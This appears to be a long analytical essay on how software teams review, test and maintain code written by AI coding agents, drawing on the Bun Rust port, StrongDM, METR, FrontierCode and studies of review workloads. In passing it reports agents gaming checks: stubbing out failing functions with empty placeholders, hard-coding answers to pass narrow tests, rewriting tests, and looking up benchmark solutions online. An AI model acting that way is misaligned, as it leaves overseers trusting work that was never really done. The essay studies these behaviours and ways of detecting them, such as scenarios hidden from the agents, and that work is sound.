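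Teams therefore need to check after merging whether they sorted changes correctly by risk. The shop could have an engineer read a random sample of the changes it merged automatically, in line with Osmani's advice to sample and audit the system. CodeRabbit, where most low-risk changes ship without human review, keeps a record of the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review must have a human review every further change until their record improves.

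Gill hasn't published figures on how well this works, and most companies couldn't copy it yet. Only 22% of the survey's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach customers. Without that tracking, an organisation can't reliably find out when it has classed a risky change as low-risk.

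## The view that software should be judged by its behaviour, not by reading its code

Some engineers would stop relying on people to read code, even for risky changes. People would instead decide what the software must do, and automated checks would run it to test whether it does. For the permissions change at the online shop, one check could log in as a customer and try to open another customer's order.

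### The case against reading line by line

In *Code review is theater now*, John Bristowe argues that reviewers often approve changes after only a glance, and that coding agents have made this harder to ignore. He writes that nobody can properly check a 40,000-line change, and that splitting it into 4,000 ten-line changes doesn't help a reviewer who took no part in the reasoning behind it. Most respondents to the LeadDev survey said they don't understand every detail of the AI-generated code they review, which partly supports his argument.

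Careful readers also miss many defects, as Kemerer and Paulk found, and reading twice as much code takes twice as many hours. A team can run more automated checks by paying for more computers. The shop could replay n randomly chosen past orders through its code and check every shipping charge. If the code gets a share p of such orders wrong, the chance that all n charges come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 correct charges, the team can be 95% confident that the code gets fewer than one order in 1,000 wrong. After 300,000, it can be equally confident that the code gets fewer than one in 100,000 wrong. The larger run needs a hundred times as much computing but hardly any more of the team's attention.

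This calculation applies only to orders like those in the sample. It also assumes that someone has supplied the right charge for each order, which is much easier for some changes than for others.

### What would replace review

Bristowe works for Octopus Deploy, which sells tools for releasing software. He would rely on the deployment pipeline, the automated steps between a finished change and its release. A team writes its requirements as rules that a computer can check, and the pipeline tests every release against them. For example, the shop could block any release of the payment code that hasn't passed a test in which the processor's reply gets lost.

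Thoughtworks would put more of the effort in before the agent starts. The tests come first and serve as the agent's specification, and mutation testing then shows whether they would detect a mistake. Engineers also design constraints that make some mistakes impossible. For example, the shop could give an order's totals before and after vouchers different types, so that the compiler would reject a shipping check that used the wrong one.

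Bristowe and Thoughtworks both still want people to read some code. Bristowe values review for sharing knowledge and for noticing that a design is wrong. Thoughtworks wants colleagues to work on difficult designs together and occasionally read parts of the agent-written code as a team, so that everyone understands the system.

Bristowe's evidence against review is weaker than his argument. He cites an analysis by Faros AI in which incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. Those pull requests presumably also went through automated checks, so the rise doesn't show that review was what failed.

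### A million new lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because its code used memory after releasing it or never released it. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how coding agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026 while trying to preserve the program's behaviour. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, so his account is also publicity for his employer.

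Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then compiled a table of how long each piece of data must stay in memory. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. About 50 workflows ran over the 11 days, each dividing a job among many agents, with up to 64 agents working at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, and two others looked for reasons it was wrong without seeing the first agent's reasoning.

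The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which could run on both versions because Bun's developers had written it in TypeScript rather than Zig. On Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms. He had not deleted or skipped any tests, and he confirmed by hand that they were running. He had reason to be careful, because agents he had told to make the code compile had replaced some failing functions with empty placeholders.

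The merged change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take one person about 5,000 hours to read at 200 lines an hour. Sumner read the guide and the memory table, monitored the agents' output for most of the 11 days and compared "a lot of the code" with the Zig original, though he doesn't say how much. He also checked whether the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two versions. When agents kept making the same mistake, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code himself. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

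### What the tests missed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, or faults that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code ran a necessary step inside an assertion, which checks that a condition is true. Zig runs that step in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent leaves it out of the version that users receive. As a result, a feature that updates a web page while a programmer edits it stopped working in some projects. A person comparing the two lines could easily have missed the difference too.

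Another regression would have been easier to notice by reading the code. An agent had filled in a temporary value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. A comment next to the value described it as a stand-in, so anyone who read that line would probably have asked about it. The lower limit also exposed an old counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

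In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator Andrew Kelley (2026) objects that the same test suite had failed to catch the bugs that made Sumner want to leave Zig, and asks why anyone should trust it to check a million new lines. He is right that passing the tests doesn't make the port correct. But Sumner needed the new version to be better than the old one, not free of bugs, and Rust's compiler rejects some of the mistakes that the tests had missed. That protection is incomplete, because about 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler allows operations it can't check.

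The port has held up in use. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since version 2.1.181, released on 17 June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed the switch in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, had struggled with memory leaks and with connections that didn't recover after a pause. It tested the Rust version for these known failures and found none, but the test couldn't rule out new ones.

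The first stable release in Rust, *Bun 1.4*, came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Tero Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists the release dates that Sumner announced and missed, starting with 7 July. The release also included many new features, so the port may not have caused the delay. Bun 1.4.1 then fixed 202 issues, and Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) reports another 166 fixes in October. These totals include fixes for older problems, so they don't show how many more regressions came from the port.

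### Why a port is easier to check than a new feature

*Bun's problem may be developing in the open* (2026) calls the result "transpiled code", meaning that the agents translated the original code mechanically and left turning it into natural Rust for later. The post describes this success as unsurprising, because language models are good at translation and a large test suite catches their mistakes.

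In a port, the old program also shows what the new one should do. If the shop ported its shipping code to Rust, it could run 300,000 past orders through both versions and compare the charges. People would only have to examine the orders whose charges differed. The same method would work for splitting the long shipping function into three, since that change isn't meant to alter any charge either.

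Such a comparison can't detect a fault that both versions share. The shop's original code charged for shipping on orders of exactly 50 euros. The comparison would pass a port that copied this mistake and flag one that corrected it.

A new feature has no old version to compare it with. Suppose the shop wants to offer free shipping to members of a loyalty scheme. Someone has to decide whether members still need to spend 50 euros, whether the offer covers orders sent abroad and what happens if a membership expires before the parcel leaves. If the agent makes these decisions and then writes the tests, the tests will only check that the code follows them. In the earlier shipping example, a colleague raised the voucher question when she read the change. A team that stops reading the code has to think of such questions before the agent starts, or it will learn about them from customers.

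### Scenarios hidden from the agents

StrongDM, which makes software that controls access to companies' systems, has tried this approach on new software. A team of three started in July 2025 with a ban on writing code by hand. Justin McCarthy (2026) gives a second rule in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*: "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Agents work from written specifications and keep revising the code until it passes the team's checks.

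McCarthy found that ordinary tests weren't enough because agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned the answer a narrow test expected. At the shop, an agent that had to pass only the test for a 50-euro order could make shipping free for everyone. Like Osmani, McCarthy warns that agents can also rewrite tests stored in the codebase.

The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase, where the coding agents couldn't see them. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, examples that researchers keep out of an AI model's training so they can test it on something new. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares them to an outside team of testers, which is effective but expensive.

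At the shop, a hidden scenario could have a customer put 55 euros' worth of goods in her basket, redeem a 10-euro voucher and pay for shipping. An agent that had made all shipping free would fail.

Some of StrongDM's products contain AI and don't behave the same way every time, so a single pass or fail isn't very informative. The team instead measures "satisfaction", the share of all runs through all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. An AI model can judge the runs, and if it approves 970 of 1,000, satisfaction is 97%.

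The team also had agents build working imitations of the outside services its software connects to, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these copies and simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. According to Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, the agents worked from the services' public documentation. They aimed to make each copy fully compatible with the standard software customers use to connect to the real service.

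Hiding the scenarios makes cheating harder, but the protection weakens if the team keeps telling the agents which ones failed, because the agents can then adjust the code to those cases. The scenarios also cover only situations that someone thought of, and an imitation of a service can differ from the real one. If the shop's copy of its payment processor recognised repeated requests for longer than the real one does, a customer could still pay twice.

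An average can also hide a serious failure. At 99.9% satisfaction, the one bad run in 1,000 could be one where a customer opens a stranger's order. This matters for StrongDM's own product, because its team was building software to manage users' permissions. It would be safer to set a separate limit of zero in testing for failures that nobody can undo.

McCarthy gives no figures for defects or security incidents, and the team had worked this way for less than seven months when he published his account. He shows that a small team can build software without reading the code, but not that the software is as reliable as reviewed code. The approach may also be expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI use, and Willison finds it far less interesting if it really adds $20,000 a month for each engineer. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents,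 Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that existing regulation isn't ready for the way this practice shifts responsibility for what software does.

### Changes that pass the tests but aren't good enough to merge

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how well passing automated tests predicts whether a maintainer will accept a change (METR, 2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open source projects. Its automated grader runs tests on an AI model's solution and marks it right or wrong. METR asked four maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 AI-generated pull requests as they would in real life. Five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, wrote the pull requests, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written each change.

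Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR counted that rate as a score of 100%, so a model scored 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

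The maintainers rejected some changes for failing to solve the problem or for breaking other code. Better tests could catch those faults, so the faults are evidence against these particular tests more than against judging software by its behaviour. The maintainers rejected others that worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which testing a program's behaviour can't detect.

The study doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a person can usually revise a change after review. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended abandoning the benchmark in February because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems or solutions in training. Contamination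 makes the scores a poor guide to the models' ability, but it matters less for METR's comparison of two judgements of the same changes.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write the tests in a pull request to check one specific solution, so those tests may fail another solution that works equally well.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark that tries to measure directly whether maintainers would accept a change. The team worked with maintainers of 36 open source projects on 150 difficult tasks. The maintainers listed what a solution must do before they would merge it, and what would make it better. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

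These scores are weak evidence about routine changes because the researchers wanted hard tasks. Newer models may also do better. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version of the benchmark that also gives zero to runs in which an agent unfairly looked up a solution online.

One task shows how two programs can behave identically when only one is acceptable. The agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there.

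This fault would cause trouble for an agent as well as a person, since either would have to find every line that bypasses the function. It would therefore matter even to someone who expects agents to do all future maintenance and might not care whether the code is pleasant for people to read.

FrontierCode also shows that teams can automate part of a maintainer's judgement. One of its checks runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail. For the shipping correction, a test for a 50-euro order would be useless if it also passed on the old code. Other checks limit which files an agent may change, or use an AI model to judge the style.

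Writing such checks takes time. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, while a person reading 200 lines an hour needs 45 minutes for a 150-line change. A software team would need less than 40 hours, because it doesn't have to grade many different solutions fairly. Even so, automated checks are most likely to be worth writing when a requirement, such as a ban on bypassing the warning function, applies to many changes. For a decision that comes up only once, reading the change will often take less time.

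## What happens to human review when the volume of changes grows

Each of the five views assumes something about how people behave when coding agents send them more code than they can read. Reviewers might let changes wait, or they might keep up by reading less. Company records from 2026 contain evidence of both.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured progress by the number of pull requests merged per engineer per month. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He, Shyam Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tracked what happened next, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of when each developer used the coding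 tools Cursor and Claude Code.

The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored. The researchers treat the company's gains as an upper bound for the industry because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new codebases, where AI helped most.

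AI may not have caused all of the increase. Early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would exaggerate the effect. The researchers compared each developer with her own past, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after she starts using AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, her output has risen by 30% and theirs by 10%. Dividing 1.30 by 1.10 gives 1.18, so the estimated effect of AI is an 18% increase.

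Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and "staggered" when people start at different times. In its simplest form with a separate term for each month, the model is

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β·Adoptedᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests that developer i opened in month t. The term αᵢ stands for the developer's usual output, and δₜ for anything that affected everyone that month, such as a holiday. Adoptedᵢₜ is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise, and εᵢₜ is the variation left over. Using AI multiplies output by e^β on average.

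The gain from AI grows with practice, which a single average doesn't show, so the researchers added a term for each developer's accumulated use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising afterwards. Their main estimate is that output was 1.46 times its earlier level at the level of use in April 2026. The size of the gain is uncertain, since estimates of the average effect range from 14% to 42% across versions of the single-step model. The method also assumes that developers who adopted AI would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their output was flat before they adopted it, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

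This comparison with each developer's past supports the claim about output. It doesn't cover the decline in human review, which the researchers could only track across the whole company, with nothing to compare it to.

### Many more approvals, but few more comments

The company's engineers opened 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a substantive review, meaning one with at least one written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

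Percentages of a growing total can be misleading, so it helps to turn them into counts. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages apply to the same two periods, they work out roughly as follows:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive human review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
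| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per person hardly rose. The company's monthly records show the same pattern. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Nearly all the extra work reviewers took on was approving changes without comment.

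The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. An automated reviewer looked at at least half of these, since only 16% of all pull requests lacked an automated review. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so some of the decline in human review resulted from the company's decision rather than from reviewers cutting corners.

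Human review became less common for everyone's changes, whether or not AI wrote them. The company doesn't seem to have singled out AI-written code for less review. When Hao He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review.

### Careful review stayed slow

Across the company, the 90th-percentile time from first saved edit to merge rose to about 66 hours in 2025. It then fell in early 2026, although engineers were opening more pull requests than ever.

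For changes with a substantive human review, the 90% mark rose from 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure fell because fewer changes went through this slower review.

After the June 2025 announcement, AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author, and they received 9% more comments from people. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers had more questions rather than more corrections. AI-labeled changes may also involve harder tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the delay.

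These results are consistent with a team having a fixed amount of attention. Reviewers who examine an AI-written change spend longer on it, and they approve or skip more of the others.

### What reverts miss

Judging by how often engineers had to undo changes, the thinner review does not seem to have let in many more serious mistakes relative to the number of changes. Pull requests that reverted an earlier change became a slightly smaller share of the total. At the April 2026 level of AI use, their number per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8.

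But a revert is only one response to a mistake, and often the least convenient. If the online shop discovered that its code subtracted vouchers at the wrong point, a developer would probably correct the line and keep the rest of the change, so no revert would appear in the records. A team also can't revert a mistake that nobody has noticed, and it may prefer to repair an old change if later work depends on it. Code that works but is harder to maintain wouldn't show up as a revert either.

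Fixes are therefore a useful second measure, and a less reassuring one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than any other kind. Hao He and colleagues had no access to the company's list of reported problems, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or repairing new code. In the seven days after merging an AI-authored change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a fix in the same codebase than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, with no clear excess of repairs.

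This test is coarse, because it doesn't check whether the fix touched the same code, and a week is too short for many faults to surface. The study's comparison of AI-authored and other pull requests records whether each pull request was itself a revert, so it can't show whose code engineers were reverting. The evidence suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse, and the researchers claim no more than that.

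### Slower review at 655 firms

The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton report results that look quite different in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). They used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. They also used a staggered difference-in-differences design, but compared whole firms before and after adopting AI tools. In their data, coding agents led to longer reviews, more comments and a larger share of changes sent back for revision.

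The two economists have revised their working paper several times. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the version of 14 November covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with 445 million recorded events from January 2021 to August 2026. He reports these estimates for firms that adopted coding agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
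| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer to start | +59.9% |
| Time from start of review to approval | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Work devoted to coding | −22.7% |
| Work devoted to review | +43.4% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7%, borderline |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

An issue here is a task or problem in the tracking program Jira, so resolved issues are a rough measure of finished work. The estimated total delay rose by less than either of its parts, which couldn't happen if all three estimates were simple averages over the same changes. They may come from separate calculations or samples, so small differences between them mean little.

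By Little's law, 35.7% more changes that each wait 56.1% longer mean about 2.1 times as many changes awaiting approval at any moment. A firm that had 50 open pull requests would now have about 106.

Woodruff had argued two days earlier that most teams respond to the growing volume by approving changes without really reading them. After reading the November paper, he withdrew that claim and concluded that the typical firm is "reading harder". The estimates only partly support this. Work devoted to review grew by 43.4% and lines of code by 44%, so if the two figures can be combined, reviewers spent about as much effort per line as before. A longer interval between the first look at a change and its approval may also be mostly time spent waiting for answers. Reviewers seem to have kept up their effort per line, which is more than the first company's records suggest, but it isn't clear that they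 increased it.

Firms found this effort by moving people from coding to review, but there is a limit to how far they can do this. According to Woodruff, the reviewer already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews. He takes the study's other figure, 17.2%, as the share to expect if firms chose reviewers at random, but the two figures add up to exactly 100%, so 17.2% may be the remaining reviews. Either way, people who already know the code do most of the reviews, and newly hired engineers need time to learn it.

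### The price of a slow review

Chen and Stratton built a model in which AI speeds up coding but can also lower the quality of what reaches reviewers. They used it to simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current speed, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%, which would leave firms with 2.8 times the output of the first case.

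These numbers depend on the model and leave out the consequences of mistakes that a faster review would miss, but they illustrate the pressure on reviewers well. Woodruff expects executives to focus on the larger figure. He warns that a firm can speed up approvals either with smaller changes and better tests or by letting more changes through automatically, and that a chart of approval times wouldn't show which it had done. At the company that doubled its output, for example, overall delays shrank in 2026 while careful reviews remained slow.

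Woodruff also argues that the review bottleneck works, because more code of lower quality is arriving and customers don't report more bugs. That is a plausible reading of one study, but reverts stayed flat at the first company too, where people reviewed a much smaller share of the changes. If crude measures of quality look the same whether human review expands or shrinks, they can't show that review keeps bugs out. Both measures also miss too much to show that a team can safely do without it. Bug reports depend on someone noticing a fault and writing it down, and the November paper has no data on outages. One of the 21 engineers interviewed for it did describe outages caused by AI-generated changes, after which the firm required a senior engineer to approve all such code.

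The figures are also tentative, because the paper hasn't been peer-reviewed and the size of the effects has changed within months, though their direction has stayed the same. Reports on the previous version, including TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, gave increases of 23% in pull requests and 49% in review time, with no significant rise in finished work. That version's data ended in March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

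Jellyfish supplied the data and has an interest in persuading firms to measure their engineers' work. Its agreement with Chen and Stratton let it check their manuscript for confidential information but not for scientific content. Woodruff suspects that Jellyfish's customers, who are willing to pay for such measurements, are more disciplined than most firms.

### Eight times the lines, a fifth more releases

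A third set of records follows code through to its release to users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) linked the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers to logs of their AI use. They matched developers who adopted a tool with similar ones and followed both groups over time. Their basic measure is the commit, a set of edits that a developer saves to the project's history.

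Completion tools raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. With all three in use, the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases, or versions published for users, by 30%. A developer who used to make 100 commits per release would now make about 215.

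With agents that work alongside a developer, the increase in output shrinks between writing code and releasing it. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. The average pull request would then contain about five times as many lines as before, but at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, lines and pull requests grew at nearly the same rate. Part of the difference may be that much public code belongs to people working alone, and nobody has to agree to read what they write.

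In both studies, finished work grew only about a third as much as pull requests, measured by releases on GitHub and by resolved issues at the 655 firms. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, the steps that people still carry out by hand, which limit output like the slowest step in Goldratt's production line. Review is an obvious candidate, but so are testing, preparing a release and deciding what to build, and their counts of commits and releases can't separate these. Counting releases also understates the gain if each release now contains more improvements than before.

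Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can handle manual steps that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. If the 82.8% figure is any guide, review depends on both, so it may be among the last steps to speed up.

### Agents' pull requests on public GitHub

Company records are private, so most research on how people review agents' work uses public GitHub projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61.38% of agent-authored pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review.

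People may have reviewed these pull requests without leaving a record. The developer who instructed the agent may have read every line on her own computer, then merged the change herself without commenting. A maintainer may have read a bad change and closed it without explanation. Other pull requests may have been experiments that nobody meant to merge. The figure measures how often people leave a record of their review, and a project's only active maintainer may have no one to leave one for.

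Of the 12,975 pull requests with a recorded review, 4,034 (31.1%) had mixed review, by both people and automated reviewers. The paper gives the share as 40.34%, but that does not match its counts and looks like a slip in which the count of 4,034 became 40.34.

The evidence on speed is also mixed. Earlier GitHub studies cited by Hao He and colleagues found that maintainers accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, yet merge the accepted ones faster. But at companies studied by LinearB, which sells software for managing engineering teams, agents' pull requests wait more than five times as long for a review as other changes, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. The data cover 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. The best-performing organisations merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of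 those written by people. Weaker ones merged only 37% of agents' pull requests.

A likely reason for the long wait is that a change opened by an agent may have no owner to press for a review. At the company with the doubling goal, developers opened the AI-authored changes in the study under their own names, and those changes waited only about 15% longer for a first human review than other changes. LinearB's customers may differ from that company in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

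Long waits for review don't always come from too much code. Kraken, a LinearB customer, found that its reviews were slow because reviewers were unavailable or in the wrong time zones, not because changes were large. The company more than halved its 90th-percentile review time in four months, according to Business News This Week's *LinearB launches Agentic Studio*, though this is a press release and so is likely to feature a success. A team with slow reviews should check for such causes before blaming its AI agents.

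### Why one study finds thinner review and the other slower review

The results from the single company and the 655 firms conflict less than they seem to. At the single company, too, careful reviews became slower, and AI-authored changes drew more comments. The average number of human comments per change there rose after June 2025 by roughly 40% on the researchers' scale. This is close to the 38.6% Chen and Stratton found, though something else that changed at the company in those months may explain the rise.

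The average number of comments per change can rise even as fewer changes receive any. Suppose reviewers leave five comments on each of four changes out of ten and none on the other six, an average of two per change. Later they leave 14 comments on each of two changes out of ten and none on the other eight. The average has risen by 40%, to 2.8, but the share of changes with a comment has halved. Researchers would conclude that review had become more thorough if they reported only the average, or less thorough if they reported only the share.

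The measured change in human review also depends on whether automated comments are counted. Hao He and colleagues removed comments by automated reviewers, which made up about half of the total. Across the firms in Chen and Stratton's previous version, comments per change rose by 35%, and AI agents wrote 23.3% of all comments in March 2026, as UA.News reports. If the 35% rise includes AI agents' comments, and they had written almost none before, people wrote only about 4% more comments per change (1.35 × 0.767 ≈ 1.04), rather than the 35% more they wrote if it excludes them.

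Part of the difference is probably real, because companies can choose what happens when reviewers fall behind. Changes queue up if a person must approve each one before it is merged. Letting an AI reviewer approve some of them shortens the queue, but people then read a smaller share of the changes. The single company started doing this late in the study. Most of the 655 firms also use AI review tools (79.1% in the November version), but the low share of AI comments suggests that many use them alongside human reviewers rather than as replacements.

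A study of one company also can't show how common its choice is. This company pushed unusually hard to use AI, and it was probably fast to begin with. Even at the 2025 peak, 90% of its merged changes were finished within 66 hours. At the firms in the previous version of Chen and Stratton's paper, the average change took 7.03 days before agents and 10.48 days after, according to TechRadar. A few changes left open for months can inflate an average, so the real difference in speed between this company and those firms may be smaller. An average over hundreds of firms would also hide a minority that had almost stopped human review, if the majority had slowed down.

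The two studies may describe different stages of one process. Delays at the single company grew during 2025, much as they did elsewhere, and fell only once more changes skipped human review. Other firms may also let more changes skip review when their queues grow too long. The Harvard estimates don't show this yet, as the increase in delay rose from 49% to 56.1% when newer data came in.

### Which explanations the records can test

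Chen and Stratton could check the effect of different measures with their existing data, which include GitHub reviews and comments. They could calculate the shares of changes that received a substantive human review, a silent approval or neither. If the substantive share fell at most firms while the average number of comments rose, the two studies' findings would be consistent. Separating people's comments from those of AI agents would show how much human attention each change receives.

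The effect of automatic approval is harder to isolate. Researchers could use the records to group firms by how often they merge changes without a person's approval, then compare delays before and after the firms adopted agents. Long queues at firms that require human approval and short queues at firms that don't would support the idea that the approval rule determines how overload shows up. But firms choose their own rules, and those with the most dangerous software may be the strictest, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of the rule with the reasons for choosing it. A firm that changed its rule on a known date would provide better evidence.

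Following the earliest adopters for longer would test whether firms first review changes more slowly and then cut back on human review. If so, delays at the same firms would have to rise, then fall as human coverage drops. A fall in delays alone could also mean that reviewers had become faster or that agents had started writing better code.

None of these records can show whether a reviewer who approved a change without comment understood it. To find out, someone would have to ask reviewers about the code afterwards, or plant known mistakes in the changes they review and count how many they catch.

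## Whether people can understand and maintain code that agents wrote

If an agent at the online shop rewrites the function that calculates shipping charges, three people may need to understand the result: the developer who submits it, the colleague who reviews it and whoever has to change it a year later. One of them may understand it when another doesn't. The developer may not know how the function works even though a stranger could follow it in ten minutes, or she may understand it perfectly but leave the company before it needs a repair. Experiments on submitters and on later maintainers have had different results, so findings about one group can't be assumed to apply to the other.

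### What the submitter learns

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether engineers learn less about a programming tool when an AI assistant helps them use it. They recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who had used Python at least once a week for over a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do other work while they wait for something, such as a server's reply.

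The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One randomly chosen group had an AI assistant beside the code that could write the correct solution on request, and the other group coded by hand. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, mostly on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind Trio. They knew the quiz was coming, but Shen and Tamkin had also encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

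The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors. Anthropic, which published the study, suggests that people who coded by hand ran into more errors and learned from fixing them. The company sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

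Scores varied widely with the way people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to check their understanding | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
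| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked questions may have been keener or better programmers to begin with, so the scores don't show that asking questions protects understanding. Only five people let the assistant write code and still did well. The way they worked is closest to that of a contributor who questions an agent until he understands its change, which Ghostty's rules allow, but five people are too few to show how well that works.

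*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with the opposite overall result. Among 211 participants, access to an assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a later test taken without AI, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The participants who gained most had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. These participants also chose how to use the assistant, but the pattern matches Shen and Tamkin's.

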